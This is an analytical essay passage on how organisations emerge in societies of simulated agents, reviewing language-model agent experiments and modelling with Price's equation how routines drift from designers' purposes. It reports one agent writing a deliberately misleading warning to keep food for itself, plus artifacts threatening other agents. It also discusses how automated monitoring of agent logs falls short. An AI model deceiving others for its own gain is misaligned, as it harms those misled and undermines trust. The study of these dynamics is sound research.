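The same measure can tell the organisation whether to grow or shrink.

Vanhée and colleagues tested the method on a simulated village that grows as its harvests improve. Two villagers who meet when food is short fight unless they are related or the police have them under control. Families have 30 members, so the chance that two random villagers are related falls from a half in a village of 60 to a tenth in a village of 300. Each attack raises the victim's dissatisfaction by 0.2, and dissatisfaction falls by 1 per cent per round. A villager votes for a police force once its dissatisfaction passes 0.7, which takes at least four attacks.

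In the run that Vanhée and colleagues describe, the village outgrew a single family after about 1,100 time units and voted for a police force at about 3,500. The villager who had survived the most fights became leader. The force at first hired far more police than it needed, then cut their number as fights became rarer. At about 7,000, after the villagers' values had drifted apart and loyalty to the leader had dropped, the village created an office to spread a common culture.

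When Vanhée and colleagues prevented villagers from voting for the police, the village still grew and founded the cultural office, but then its members fought until the village was only about the size of a family. The cultural office closed because such a small village did not need it.

The police force has all three features of an organisation. Harvesters feed the police, the police protect the harvesters, and the leader decides how many police to hire. Villagers keep a job for 20 to 70 rounds before choosing again, so the force remains as individual officers change. No outside event triggers its creation, since the vote depends only on what has happened to the villagers.

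But the researchers had already written the rules for the police, including what they do and when the village needs them. The villagers determine only whether and when to have a force and, through its leader, how large it is. They can't choose to reduce fighting by storing more food or creating a court instead. Language-model agents could propose such alternatives, since an agent can describe a new role in ordinary language and ask others to accept it. Researchers would then find it harder to predict which organisations the agents might create, and would need records of the proposals to know who designed each one.

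### When agents recognise the structure

Agents may also recognise an organisation that has emerged among them, such as a club or a neighbourhood, and treat an agent differently depending on whether it belongs. Gilbert calls this second-order emergence. In the software example, some agents might start checking each other's work before release. Other agents might then call them "the release team", send them finished code and stop accepting releases from anyone else, so that what began as a habit becomes a role that newcomers can take on.

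*Emergence and social dynamics* (2023) describes the process as a loop in which individuals' actions produce rules and regularities, and individuals then act within those structures, maintaining or changing them. The loop can exist even when individuals don't recognise the structures. In Schelling's original model, for example, households respond to their neighbours but not to the neighbourhood as a whole.

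Language and self-awareness may make a further difference. Goldspink and Gilbert's preface to AISB's *Agent Cognitive Ability and Orders of Emergence* (2008) distinguishes reflexive emergence, among agents that are aware of themselves and can use language, from non-reflexive emergence. In the same volume, Helmhout, Gazendam and Jorna describe "social constructs", shared knowledge on which recognition could rest. A social construct can include norms, roles and authority, and it lasts for a limited time. Agents that accept a widely known construct often keep to it without anyone enforcing it. Helmhout, Gazendam and Jorna note that people usually call a network of such constructs an organisation once it is legitimate, legally acknowledged and officially registered. This standard would be too strict for an artificial society with no law or register, but it correctly suggests that recognition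 can keep an organisation going after its founders have left.

Recognition is hard to detect from the resulting pattern. Gilbert added second-order emergence to Schelling's model by labelling districts red or green according to who lived there and who had lived there before, and letting agents choose districts by their labels. The agents formed clusters, as they had without labels. They also did so when house prices limited where they could move, and when they differed in tolerance. Because every version produced similar clusters, Gilbert concluded that a model has to match the evidence about individuals as well as the overall pattern.

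A researcher can test for recognition by changing only a group's label. In the software society, she could move the title "release team" to a group of agents that had never checked a release. If the other agents began sending finished code to the new group, they were responding to the title. If they kept sending it to the old group, they were probably following a habit or their experience of who did the work.

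## What populations of language-model agents have done

Language-model agents can read titles, write rules and argue about both, so they can recognise an organisation in a way that agents in older simulations could not. In Project Sid (2024), an early experiment with many such agents, the company Altera put groups of them into Minecraft and found that they took up distinct occupations. Few later experiments have also let the agents reproduce and die.

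### A world with births and deaths

*TerraLingua* most closely resembles the older models of reproducing societies. Twenty agents start at random places on a grid of 50 by 50 cells. Each starts with 50 units of energy, loses one per time step and gains more by walking onto food. It dies when its energy runs out or after 100 steps. At every step it sees only the cells around it and may send a message to the agents in view. It also chooses one action, which can be to move, give energy to a neighbour, steal energy, write something down or reproduce.

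Reproduction needs only one parent and uses 50 units of energy. The parent decides when to reproduce, chooses the child's name and can give the child extra energy. In the published example, a piece of food provides 10 units. An agent starts with 50 units and needs 150 to live its full 100 steps and have one child, so it has to find about ten pieces of food.

The child inherits eight traits. Seven describe its personality, including honesty, openness and dominance, and the eighth is its desire to reproduce. Each trait is a number that appears in the agent's prompt with a short explanation, so a dominant agent reads at every step that it is assertive and tends to lead. At each birth, every trait has a 50% chance of changing by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. All the agents run the same 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, so their weights are identical.

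Lewontin's conditions can therefore all hold in this world. Agents vary, children resemble their parents, and an agent that finds more food can have more children. But the researchers do not report whether any trait became more common over the generations. Over 16 generations, mutation alone would shift a personality trait by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.85, ignoring the limits at −1 and 1, compared with a standard deviation of only 0.58 among the founders. A family of dominant agents would be unlikely to stay dominant through a long run unless selection maintained the trait.

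The researchers ran eight versions of the world five times each, for up to 3,000 steps or until the population died out. In the standard version, food is scarce and clustered, and agents see only the latest step and a short memory they write for themselves. The researchers tell them in the prompt that they have no set goal and may explore, cooperate, compete or fight. The table gives average results for six versions. The other two are a version in which agents have no personality traits and one in which they lose 10 units of energy for everything they write.

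| Version | Change from the standard world | Duration in steps | Texts written per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| No motivation | The prompt gives only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Inert | Agents can't read what others have written | 2,251 | 3.3 |
| Long memory | Agents see the last 20 steps | 755 | 2.8 |
| Abundance | Plentiful food, and agents see the last 20 steps | 419 | 3.7 |
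| Creative | The prompt urges agents to create and innovate | 108 | 9.6 |

No agent lives longer than 100 steps, so a standard run of average length spans at least 17 successive lives. That is plenty for testing whether a pattern outlasts its members. Selection usually needs more generations than that, although a run would contain more if agents reproduced young. In the creative version, agents wrote so much that they neglected food and reproduction, and their populations barely outlived the founders.

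### How a text can carry a role

The researchers call the agents' texts artifacts. Each artifact has a name, lies in a cell or travels with an agent, and lasts as long as its author chooses, even forever. When another agent enters the cell, the artifact's text appears in that agent's prompt, and the agent can then revise, take or destroy the artifact. An agent's private memory holds at most 250 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the agent can pass on what it has learned more durably in an artifact.

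Suppose an agent spends its life recording where food appears, and leaves an artifact listing the places, with a request that readers keep the list up to date. After the agent dies, a newborn crosses the artifact's cell, reads the request and adds a line. Record-keeping is now a role, because the newborn has taken over both the activity and the expectation that somebody will do it, even though the weights have not changed, neither agent has a trait for keeping records, and the two never met.

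The published examples come close to showing agents inheriting a shared task from one another, but none quite does. In one run, agents wrote a "collaboration wiki" with a request for readers to add their names and tips, and it listed contributions by five agents. But the wiki dates from step 30 and all five names follow the pattern of the founders' names, so these agents shared the task without inheriting it from one another.

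In another case, a community wrote a guide to who should do what. It suggested that agents high in openness explore unknown areas, conscientious ones plan routes and neurotic ones look after safety, and it named four agents as examples. The agents had read their own trait scores and based these roles on them. A newcomer that found the guide could work out its role from its own scores, much as Goldsby's organisms worked out theirs from their row and column. A researcher could test whether the guide had this effect by comparing agents that had read it with agents that had the same traits but had not read it.

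The inert version provides the best evidence that reading artifacts matters, because labels for division of labour and collective memory were rarest there. The researchers also used a language model to infer which artifacts drew on earlier ones. The longest chain of descent averaged 175 artifacts in the standard world and 51 in the inert one.

The figure of 51 is surprisingly high, given that no agent in the inert world could read another's artifact. Some of those links may come from agents extending their own work or repeating what they heard in messages, and some are probably errors by the model that inferred them, so it makes sense to treat 51 as a baseline. The standard world's figure is still more than three times as high, even though its runs were shorter on average.

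On average, 41 per cent of the agents in an artifact's own community read it, compared with only 6 per cent of the agents outside, but the way the researchers formed the communities exaggerates this difference. They grouped agents using records of who had dealt with whom and counted each exchange of an artifact ten times as heavily as a message, so agents that passed artifacts to one another tended to end up in the same community. A link between parent and child counted for twice as much again, so some communities may be little more than families.

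Parents can also pass on a role through the name they choose for a child, because the child's prompt opens by identifying it by that name. In one example, an agent called Helper2_Offspring2 created Helper2_Offspring3 and announced that the child would help to collect food. The child would then read throughout its life that it was a helper. A role could pass down such a family without any artifact, and mutations in the personality traits would not change the name. Researchers could test how much of the division of labour depends on names by giving newborns neutral ones.

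Specialisation does not seem to require selection on personality traits, at least. The researchers report high levels of specialisation in every version except the inert one, even when agents had no personality traits to inherit. Agents without these traits still reproduced and died, but they differed only in what had happened to them, such as whether they had read a particular artifact or been born near food.

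### Orders, manifestos and obedience

The rarest artifacts were attempts to govern. At step 2,603 of one run, an artifact contained an order for all agents to report to a command hub and a threat against those that refused. Over the next hundred steps, other artifacts included declarations of independence and claims that such mandates were outdated. At step 2,790, a new command threatened destruction for any agent that collaborated without authorisation.

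Those two commands are 187 steps apart, so no agent alive for the first could have written the last. This lasting claim to command is the clearest sign in *TerraLingua* of a political structure that survives turnover, even if the structure consists mainly of an argument.

It is much less clear whether any agent obeyed the order, which told agents to go to the cell at (0,6). Agents in this world measure position from wherever they stand, so if another agent had carried the artifact out of the cell where it was written, the order would have sent readers to a different cell from the one its writer meant. One could check whether agents that read the order in its original cell then went six cells north more often than agents that had passed through before it existed. The researchers conclude that governance artifacts had a disproportionate influence on behaviour, but they report no such comparison.

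The wish to lead came partly from the dominance trait, which the researchers added because they expected ordinary language models to be too cooperative. Agents that score high on this trait read in its description that they control others. However, the researchers did not create a commander role or a rule that anyone should follow a commander. It would be worth checking whether commands and manifestos also appear in the version without personality traits.

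Some agents also dominated others by stealing their energy. Theft was most common in the inert version, but groups received the labels for dominance and aggression most often in the abundant one, where some agents repeatedly took energy from others that entered an area they claimed. This may have produced a hierarchy, but hardly an organisation, because the thieves did not coordinate anything for their victims. Food alone may not explain this behaviour, because the abundant version also gave agents a longer memory, and agents need memory to hold a grudge or recognise an easy victim.

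### What the automated observer can establish

The labels in these results come from the AI Anthropologist, a pair of Claude models that read the logs after each run. To guard against the labelling problems discussed earlier, it works from a fixed list of tags, may answer "none", and must support each event or behaviour with an exact quotation. It then audits its annotations against the log in a further pass.

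These safeguards do not cover the labels that matter most here, which are specialisation, division of labour, hierarchy and institutionalisation. Those labels belong to a separate group of "emergent" tags, for which the published prompts require only a keyword and a one-sentence comment, with no quotation or confidence score. The audit instructions also omit them. Reports of theft are therefore considerably better supported than reports of division of labour.

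The observer also sorted artifacts into four types, from simple information to governance, and chose the most complex type whenever several applied. One artifact it counted as an institution is an "energy sharing portal", offered to agents as a way to transfer energy. Agents can already give energy to a neighbour without it, and artifacts in this world can only hold text. The portal may have reminded agents to share, or it may have been an institution in name only.

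Differences in run length also skew some of the comparisons between groups. The researchers report that 5 per cent of all possible pairs of agents interacted in the inert version and 15 per cent in the abundant one, and they take the low figure as a sign of fragmentation. They count all pairs over a whole run, including agents that never lived at the same time. The inert runs lasted more than five times as long on average, so many more of their pairs had no chance to meet. Counting only pairs whose lives overlapped would give a fairer comparison.

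The paper announces a comparison between the AI Anthropologist and human raters but reports no results. The researchers have released their data, so others could make the comparison. Until somebody does, the artifacts and the records of births, deaths and actions are stronger evidence than the rates of "division of labour".

### Survival without successors

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, put agents under pressure to survive without letting them reproduce. Five agents, running on five different models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, pay energy for every token they generate. A call to the model costs

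0.015 × *T* × √*S*,

where *T* is the number of tokens and *S* the model's size in billions of parameters. A thousand tokens therefore cost the smallest models 30 units and the largest 45. Agents earn 200, 500 or 800 units by answering exam questions of increasing difficulty. An agent that reaches zero stops working until another agent donates energy to it.

In the basic competitive version, the three smaller agents stayed active for all 30 rounds of every run. The larger agents consistently used more energy than they earned, even when the researchers removed the surcharge for size. This resembles selection for small models, but the survivors produce no successors. If all the large agents stopped, small models would make up a larger share of the society, but their number would not increase. A donation to a stopped agent reactivates that agent and does not create a new one.

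The experiment is more informative about incentives. The researchers used one sentence in the prompt to tell agents to maximise either their own energy or the group's total, and otherwise kept the rules the same. With the shared goal, agents began donating energy to revive others, sometimes deactivating themselves as a result, and divided the questions differently.

The payment rule also encourages a division of labour. Agents that solve the same question split the reward, so two agents that both answer an 800-unit question get 400 each, when one of them could have earned 500 by answering a medium question alone. In each round the agents recommend actions to one another before choosing privately, which helps them avoid choosing the same question. Any lasting specialisation would be hard to interpret, though, because the agents run on different models and some may simply be better at certain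 questions.

Hansen and colleagues found little open conflict. Agents rarely chose sabotage, even when they would lose little by it, but in the competitive version some gave advice that served their own interests. An adviser has some influence but no authority, since the others can ignore its advice.

### Authority in a fixed population

In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for authority directly. They asked whether agents would reproduce a pattern that the sociologist Fei Xiaotong described in rural China, where people's obligations weaken as social distance grows. Their society has 18 agents, six without relatives and the rest in two families of six. The same agents take part in all 30 rounds, with no births.

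In each round, agents form communities with those they feel close to, discuss who should produce what, and decide individually how to divide their labour among three goods. Each community pools its output and shares it according to its members' preferences. Before making its next decisions, each agent responds to a series of prompts by reacting emotionally to the others, judging them morally and updating its social ties.

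The division of labour soon became almost fixed. The researchers' measure of this levelled off at 0.972 when all agents had similar skills and at 0.985 when each group was skilled at a different good. Giving the groups different skills largely built specialisation in, so the society with similar skills is more interesting. Even there, an agent may have kept to one good only because it had produced that good before. No agents left or joined, so the experiment cannot show whether a newcomer would take over a vacant job.

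Ji and colleagues measured an agent's authority by how often others adopted its proposals. Authority rose strongly with the number of proposals an agent made, with coefficients of 0.82 and 0.78 in the two kinds of society. How much an agent communicated or earned had no reliable independent effect. They concluded that authority comes from controlling the agenda.

But an agent that makes ten proposals will usually see more of them adopted than an agent that makes two, even if the others pick proposals at random. The result is evidence of authority only if the measure corrects for this. A better test would be to have different agents make the same proposal and see whether its chance of adoption changed.

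The evidence that family mattered is stronger. When agents had similar skills, 34 per cent of proposals stayed within a family and only 7 per cent went from one family to the other. Random pairing would have given about 20 and 24 per cent. Part of this gap comes from the design, because agents deliberate only within communities, which bring together agents that already feel close.

### Explorers and maintainers

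SwarmWorld, which Pal, Wang and Buehler of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in August 2026, is much larger. According to the Vietnamese news site Soha, 200 agents start as equals, and nobody appoints an engineer or a manager. They live on a grid of 72 by 54 cells, scattered with chitin, cellulose, fungi, minerals and algae. Droughts, storms and pollution strike at intervals. The agents' one long, shared task is to find materials, experiment with them, and build and program devices that make the environment more resilient.

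The researchers compared four conditions:

| Condition | Where agents live | Messages, teaching and trade | Copying other agents' programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full culture | One shared world | Yes | Yes |
| No communication | One shared world | No | Yes |
| No explicit culture | One shared world | No | No, although agents notice new machines and dwindling resources |
| Isolated search | 100 agents in 100 separate worlds | No | No |

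Records of the agents' movements show a split into two groups. Some agents ranged widely, exploring and testing, while others stayed around the devices to build, program, operate and repair them. Over shorter periods, agents switched between the roles of builder, maintainer, coordinator and scout as needs changed.

The devices may have caused much of the split between maintainers and explorers. A device stays where it was built and keeps running its program, so only nearby agents have something to repair. Biologists call coordination through traces left in the environment stigmergy. The split could be another case of foraging for work. Researchers could test this by moving some maintainers to empty ground and some explorers to a cluster of devices.

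Agents in SwarmWorld do not appear to reproduce, but they copy and modify each other's programs. In one case, an agent built a chitin device that switched on at a humidity of 0.35. Another agent copied the program, raised the threshold to 0.50 and installed it in a new device to compare the two. Copying with changes like this provides the inheritance and variation that selection requires. To show that selection took place, the researchers would need to find that better programs were copied more often, since agents might instead copy whichever machine was nearest.

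At the end, the researchers withdrew all the agents and exposed the machines to a series of disasters. The machines from the shared world without explicit culture scored an average of 0.0446 for the services they kept running, about 25 per cent higher than the 0.0356 for the best results from the isolated worlds.

Soha reports that isolated agents had the same opportunity to make decisions, which could mean the same number of decisions per agent or per world. If it was per agent, many builders in one world beat the best solitary builder by only a quarter. The gain from sharing is more striking if it was per world. The technology site Envisioning adds in its summary of the paper that isolated search remained competitive at producing the single best device, and that the functional benefits of explicit culture varied with the outcome and the timescale.

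The abandoned village outlasted its members, and what they had made still worked. But it was no longer an organisation, because no agents were left to fill its roles.

Only one of these four studies has agents that inherit traits from a parent:

| Study | Do agents reproduce? | What passes between agents | Is there selection among agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TerraLingua* | Yes | Traits with mutation, a name and artifacts | Possible, but the researchers did not measure it |
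| Hansen and colleagues | No | Advice and energy | No, although some agents drop out |
| Ji and colleagues | No | Proposals and shared goods | No |
| SwarmWorld | No births reported | Machines and, in some conditions, programs and messages | No, but programs may be under selection |

### Three explanations of the same roles

If selection did not produce these explorers, benefactors and would-be commanders, local incentives are the simplest candidate explanation. An agent beside a broken machine has a reason to repair it, and an agent that expects others to work on a hard question has a reason to try an easier one. Agents with simple response thresholds can divide labour on this basis without any training on text. If such agents also split into explorers and maintainers in SwarmWorld, the language model would not be needed to explain the split.

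Alternatively, the agents may be imitating human organisations. Their training text is full of wikis, hubs, protocols and manifestos, and the artifacts in *TerraLingua* have these names. The energy sharing portal supports this explanation because it has the form of a human institution but gives agents no ability they lacked, so incentives alone would not lead an agent to write it. Imitation could also explain the results of Ji and colleagues. They told no agent about Fei's theory, but a large model's training text very probably covers family obligations in Chinese villages, and quite possibly includes Fei's own work.

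Researchers removed parts of the agents' prompted psychology to test whether the agents were merely imitating societies described in the model's training data. The agents still specialised, but their finer patterns of coordination changed, so those patterns do not come from the language model alone. The test cannot rule out imitation, because prompts about emotion, morality and belonging may themselves cue the model to imitate those societies.

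Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, favours an explanation based on training to work with other agents. A model rewarded in training for dividing problems among many copies of itself may keep that habit in any society it joins. It would then form teams even where no payment encouraged it, and those teams might not resemble human ones.

Training with other agents is unlikely to explain everything in these experiments. *TerraLingua* used a model that DeepSeek had trained mainly to reason through problems, and its agents still wrote job descriptions for one another. The researchers attribute the agents' general cooperativeness to training that makes models agreeable to people. Training with other agents may matter far more in newer models.

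An experiment could vary all three factors at once. It would use two versions of one model, identical except that only one has trained with other agents. Each version would populate societies with two tasks. In half of these societies, agents would be penalised for changing tasks, which would favour specialising. In the other half, they would earn a bonus for alternating. The researchers would also describe the tasks as coding and testing in a software company to half of the societies, and in invented words to the rest.

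That makes eight kinds of society. With 20 runs of each, the experiment would need 160 runs. Each run would count as one observation because its agents influence one another.

| Explanation | What the experiment should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Local incentives | Specialists where specialising pays and rotation where alternating pays, whatever the wording or training |
| Imitation of human organisations | Specialists and managers in the software company even where alternating pays, and fewer of them with invented words |
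| Training to work with other agents | Faster or more effective organisation by the trained version, with either wording |

The results would probably be mixed. Training might only make agents better at noticing which behaviour is rewarded. The trained agents would then specialise more in one half of the societies and rotate roles more in the other. Invented words also only partly prevent imitation, because a model may recognise a production line under any name. A model trained on text without any descriptions of organisations would allow a cleaner comparison, but it would cost far more and would lack much other knowledge too.

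None of these explanations requires agents to reproduce. To add selection to the same experiment, the researchers could let agents reproduce, with offspring inheriting their parents' traits in half of the populations and getting random traits in the other half. If both halves developed the same specialists at the same speed, selection on traits would not have contributed to specialisation.

### Whether the agents have anything at stake

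Sceptics doubt that such structures have much substance, whichever explanation is right. Their best example is Moltbook, a social network for language-model agents that opened in early 2026. The agents there wrote a great deal and appeared to form communities, but researchers who examined the exchanges found that the posts had little effect on what any of the agents did next. By the definitions used here, such a community has neither linked roles nor coordination, whatever its size.

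A common reply is that Moltbook gave its agents nothing to do together, and that agents need a shared task with real consequences. SwarmWorld partly supports this, since a repaired machine keeps running and a badly programmed one fails in the next drought, whatever the agents write about it. The same reasoning suggests giving more weight to *TerraLingua*'s records of gifts and thefts than to its manifestos, because food, energy and death have consequences there, while artifacts have them only if an agent acts on the text.

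A deeper objection is that agents with nothing at stake cannot have real conflicts of interest. Leaders, police and courts exist in human societies largely because people want incompatible things and suffer when they lose. A language-model agent that "dies" in a simulation loses nothing that mattered to it. The same model may be writing both sides of a dispute between two agents, and researchers can end the dispute by editing a prompt.

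In two studies, any interest the agents had in survival was weak and came mostly from their instructions. When Hansen and colleagues changed one sentence of the instructions, agents gave away the energy they needed to keep running. The creative agents in *TerraLingua* needed food and had limited lifespans like the others, but a prompt about innovation was enough to make them stop looking for food.

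Agents can compete for a resource without caring whether they lose it. One agent in *TerraLingua* left a warning that food was scarce to the south, and wrote in its reasoning that it wanted to mislead the others and keep the way clear for itself. An agent that believed the warning would have gone elsewhere and perhaps starved. The episode doesn't show that either agent cared about the outcome, but it is a conflict of interest in the sense that matters for a society's structure, because one agent's gain was another's loss and the deception could change who survived.

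Reproduction weakens the objection further. An agent's goals last only as long as its instructions in a fixed population, but a reproducing population can pass behaviour on. A family that steals or deceives successfully leaves more descendants, and if the children inherit the behaviour, it spreads whether or not any of them wants anything. Conflicts of interest between families could then persist without any feeling, as they do between parasites and hosts in Tierra.

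*TerraLingua* has not yet shown whether frequent thieves leave more or fewer surviving descendants than other agents, or whether thieves' children steal more than their neighbours do. A researcher could test both using its logs, which record who stole from whom and who descended from whom.

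## How an emergent structure departs from its intended function

Theft in *TerraLingua* might persist just because it feeds the thieves' families. Useful structures can also persist for reasons that have little to do with their purpose. In the software example, the user may want a release team because it stops bugs from reaching customers, while the team survives because nobody else can publish code. The difference hardly matters as long as the team catches the bugs, but the team could keep its position even if it caught none.

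### Intentions, goals, functions and side effects

In *Emergent Functionality Among Intelligent Systems*, Castelfranchi and Conte (1992) sort the effects of an action into three kinds. An effect is "finalistic" if the agent has it as a goal, and accidental if it merely happens. It is functional if the agent doesn't aim at it but behaves as it does because the behaviour has that effect. For example, a lion roars at another lion, and a gazelle overhears and runs away. The gazelle's escape is accidental because it doesn't influence whether lions roar. The other lion's reaction is functional because roaring was selected for producing such reactions.

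Their definition of a function requires a series of instances, each of which produces the next, such as generations of an animal or copies of a routine. Some trait of these instances has an effect that they neither intend nor know about. The effect is a function of the trait if it influences reproduction so that further instances with the same trait become more likely.

The 1992 definition's condition about knowledge is awkward for language-model agents, which often write down why things happen. If testers keep their budgets because their reports reassure the user, and the testers work this out, reassurance stops being a function under that definition, even though it still secures their budgets. It seems better to call an effect an emergent function whenever it explains why the structure persists, whether or not anyone has noticed it.

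Castelfranchi and Conte also describe cases in which people's actions serve someone else's purpose. In one example, two people go to a gallery, each intending to destroy the same picture. A guard stops one of them, which leaves the other free to tear it. If neither knew about the other, they cooperated accidentally, and if they planned it together, they cooperated intentionally. But a third person might have arranged the attack to raise the value of her own pictures by the same artist. The two vandals then carry out a plan that exists only in her mind, perhaps without knowing about her or each other.

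If selection replaces a planner, no one has the plan in mind. In Castelfranchi and Conte's example of a market, producers want to sell and consumers want useful goods. Consumers avoid inefficient goods, so quality rises, although neither side intended this.

A society of agents that people have built usually mixes these cases, so four things need separating:

| | In the release team | How a researcher could identify it |
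|---|---|---|
| What the designers intend | Fewer bugs reach customers | Ask the designers or read their specification |
| What the agents want | Each checker wants to clear its queue | Read the agents' instructions, then change the rewards and see what the agents do |
| The effect that keeps the structure in being | Nobody can publish code without the team's approval | Let agents publish without approval and see whether the team shrinks |
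| A side effect | The team's reports fill other agents' contexts | Shorten the reports and see whether the team carries on as before |

A structure's intended and emergent functions can coincide. If the user reviewed the team every week and closed it whenever more bugs got through, catching bugs would be both. It can also be hard to tell a function from a side effect. In Chaturvedi and colleagues' colonies, exchange grew although the group-level objective did not reward it. Whether that exchange is a function or a side effect depends on whether the colonies need it.

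Castelfranchi (2014), in *For a science of layered mechanisms*, argues that an explanation of behaviour has to cover the internal goals that regulate an action, the external functions it serves, and "immergence", the process by which an emergent order affects the minds of the agents that produce it. For example, a checker that reads only requests for approval might come to treat giving approval as its job.

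### Functions that harm the agents that sustain them

Castelfranchi and Conte point out that not every emergent effect is useful to the agents involved. Castelfranchi's *The Theory of Social Functions* (2001) extends the idea of a function from reproduction to learning. An effect can keep a behaviour going by reinforcing the beliefs and goals that led to it, even if the agent never sees the connection. The effect need not be good for anyone, so Castelfranchi allows for negative functions, which he calls kako-functions.

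Suppose a bug reaches customers, and a team of agents that releases software responds by requiring a second approval. Each release now takes longer, so the agents save up their changes and release twenty at a time instead of five. If one change in fifty contains a serious bug, a release of five changes has about a 10 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a release of twenty has about a 33 per cent chance. Releases now look more dangerous even though the code is no worse, so the team requires a third approval.

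Every agent in this example wants fewer bugs. But each added approval makes releases larger, and larger releases fail more often. These failures seem to show that the team needs more approvals, so it adds them. An agent that asked for fewer would appear reckless. The extra resources used to run the checkers are a harmful side effect, but they don't help keep the approvals in place.

The user could test whether the loop exists by requiring small releases for a month without changing the approvals. If fewer releases failed and the checkers stopped asking for further approvals, the size of the releases had been causing those requests.

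### When a rule replaces its purpose

The sociologist Robert Merton described a related process in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). A bureaucracy needs its officials to behave reliably, so it trains them to follow rules strictly and rewards them for doing so. The officials grow more attached to the rules than the work requires, and keep applying them in situations that the rule-makers never foresaw. Following the rules, originally a means, becomes an end in itself, which Merton called the displacement of goals.

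One of his examples is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Officials held that Balchen could not become an American citizen because the expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence. If the residence rule was meant to establish an applicant's ties to the country, years of service on an American expedition should have counted in his favour.

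Goal displacement is a change in what agents want, but a structure can have a harmful function without such a change. For example, approvals could multiply in the release team even if every checker cared only about bugs. Goal displacement also differs from the loss of a goal along a chain of handovers, because every official may still be able to read the original goal.

Merton's explanation relies partly on officials' careers and their loyalty to colleagues. Language-model agents have no careers, but their limited memory could lead to the same result. An agent that shortens its notes might turn "test every release on Windows, because our largest customer uses it" into "test every release on Windows". If the customer later switches to another system, an agent that has read only the short version has no reason to stop testing on Windows.

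A researcher could give all the newcomers the rule but explain the reason for it to only half of them, then tell everyone that the customer has switched. If only the agents that know the reason stop following the rule, it persists because the others don't know the reason. If both groups carry on, something else probably makes them follow rules, such as training that rewards compliance.

### The argument that structures drift

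These processes suggest a general argument that emergent structures tend to depart from their purpose:

1. A structure persists because of whatever sustains or copies it.
2. Designers value only part of what sustains or copies it.
3. Correction is weaker than retention, meaning that people and agents repair departures more slowly than the society keeps and copies them.
4. Structures therefore drift away from what their designers value.

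"Drift" here means a gradual movement in one direction. Biologists use "genetic drift" for random change, which is a different thing.

The second premise, that copying depends only partly on usefulness, is too weak to show that the structure will drift from its intended function. Suppose agents prefer to copy routines that are useful and routines that need few resources, and that useful routines need no more resources than others. Copying then depends only partly on usefulness, but the average routine still becomes more useful over time. The structure drifts only if the routines that agents copy most are worth less to the designers than the rest.

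A structure seems more likely to depart from its intended function in an established society than in a new one. At first, agents may find routines that are more useful than the existing ones and also take less effort, and these will spread. After that, a new variant can displace them only if agents copy it even more often, and skipping part of the work is one of the easier ways for a variant to get copied more.

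George Price published an equation in 1970 that measures the balance between these effects. Let *z* be a routine's value to the designers and *w* the number of successors it leaves. A bar marks an average over all the routines. From one generation to the next, average value changes by

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*.

The covariance in the first term is positive if the more valuable routines leave more successors, and negative if they leave fewer. In the second term, Δ*z* is the difference between a routine's value and the average value of its successors, and E is an average over routines. This term covers all changes to routines as agents pass them on, including mistakes, improvements and repairs.

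The equation follows from the definition of an average. The average value among the successors is E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*))/*w̄*. Subtracting the old average, *z̄*, gives the equation's two terms. The equation therefore holds for any population, but it doesn't explain why some routines leave more successors than others.

Suppose half of the testers in the software society use a thorough test worth 10 to the user, and half use a quick test worth 4. The thorough test leaves 1.1 successors on average and the quick one 1.4, perhaps because agents with a quick routine finish more jobs and so have more imitators. The average value is 7 and the average number of successors is 1.25. The covariance is the average of *w* times *z*, minus the product of their averages:

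(1.1 × 10 + 1.4 × 4)/2 − 1.25 × 7 = 8.3 − 8.75 = −0.45.

Dividing by 1.25 gives −0.36. If copies are exact, the second term is zero, so the average value falls from 7 to 6.64 in one generation. If the numbers of successors stay the same, after five generations 23 per cent of the tests are thorough and the average value is about 5.4.

The testers in this example keep their original purpose and do their job as well as before. Starting from 100 copies of each test, five generations produce 161 thorough tests and 538 quick ones, and their combined value rises from 1,400 to about 3,760. A user with unlimited computing power might be perfectly happy with this. Drift does the most harm where space or money is short. If the budget allows only 200 tests at a time, the combined value falls from 1,400 to about 1,080, because each additional quick test replaces a thorough one.

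### How strong a correction has to be

Suppose that in each generation someone finds a share *c* of the new quick tests and turns them into thorough ones. The number of quick tests then grows by a factor of 1.4(1 − *c*) per generation, while thorough tests multiply by 1.1 and also gain the corrected copies. The mixture eventually settles down:

| Quick tests corrected in each generation | Thorough tests in the long run | Average value in the long run |
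|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4 |
| 5 per cent | 23 per cent | 5.4 |
| 10.7 per cent | 50 per cent | 7 |
| 15 per cent | 70 per cent | 8.2 |
| 21.4 per cent or more | All | 10 |

The third premise, that correction is weaker than retention, therefore needs to be quantified. Correcting 5 per cent of quick tests doesn't prevent the decline, but it stops the decline well above the bottom. Correcting 15 per cent doesn't eliminate quick tests, but it leaves the society better off than it was at the start. Correction is weaker than retention in both cases, but only the first is drift away from what the user wants.

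Designers can also discard quick tests without replacing them. This lowers the number of successors quick tests leave, so designers become part of what sustains or copies the structure. For the thorough test to keep its share, they need to discard 21.4 per cent of the quick ones, since 1.4 × 0.786 is 1.1. If they discard fewer, the quick test still takes over, but more slowly, because nobody is producing extra thorough tests to make up for the losses.

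A check that mistakenly removes thorough tests must remove more of the quick ones to stop them from spreading. If it removes 30 per cent of quick tests and 15 per cent of thorough ones, each quick test leaves an average of 0.98 successors and each thorough one about 0.94, so the share of quick tests still grows. A check that removed fewer tests but made no mistakes could do more good.

The timing of the user's inspections matters as much as their accuracy. If agents copy routines every hour and the user inspects them once every 40 working hours, 40 generations pass between inspections. If thorough tests started out as numerous as the others, they would make up fewer than one in 10,000 by the next inspection. In a society with room for only a few hundred tests, there would probably be no thorough ones left for the user to choose.

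### Societies without selection, and agents that know better

The calculation depends on some routines leaving more successors than others, and in many societies of agents they don't. In a tree of spawned helpers, each routine usually ends when the job does. If every routine leaves exactly one successor, the covariance is zero and selection can't lower the average value.

A structure can still depart from its purpose through the second term. If each agent that takes over a routine leaves out a step and makes the routine 2 per cent less valuable, it loses about a third of its value in 20 handovers, even without competition between variants. Goal displacement could work this way. It would need a different remedy, because choosing between routines doesn't help if all of them are getting worse.

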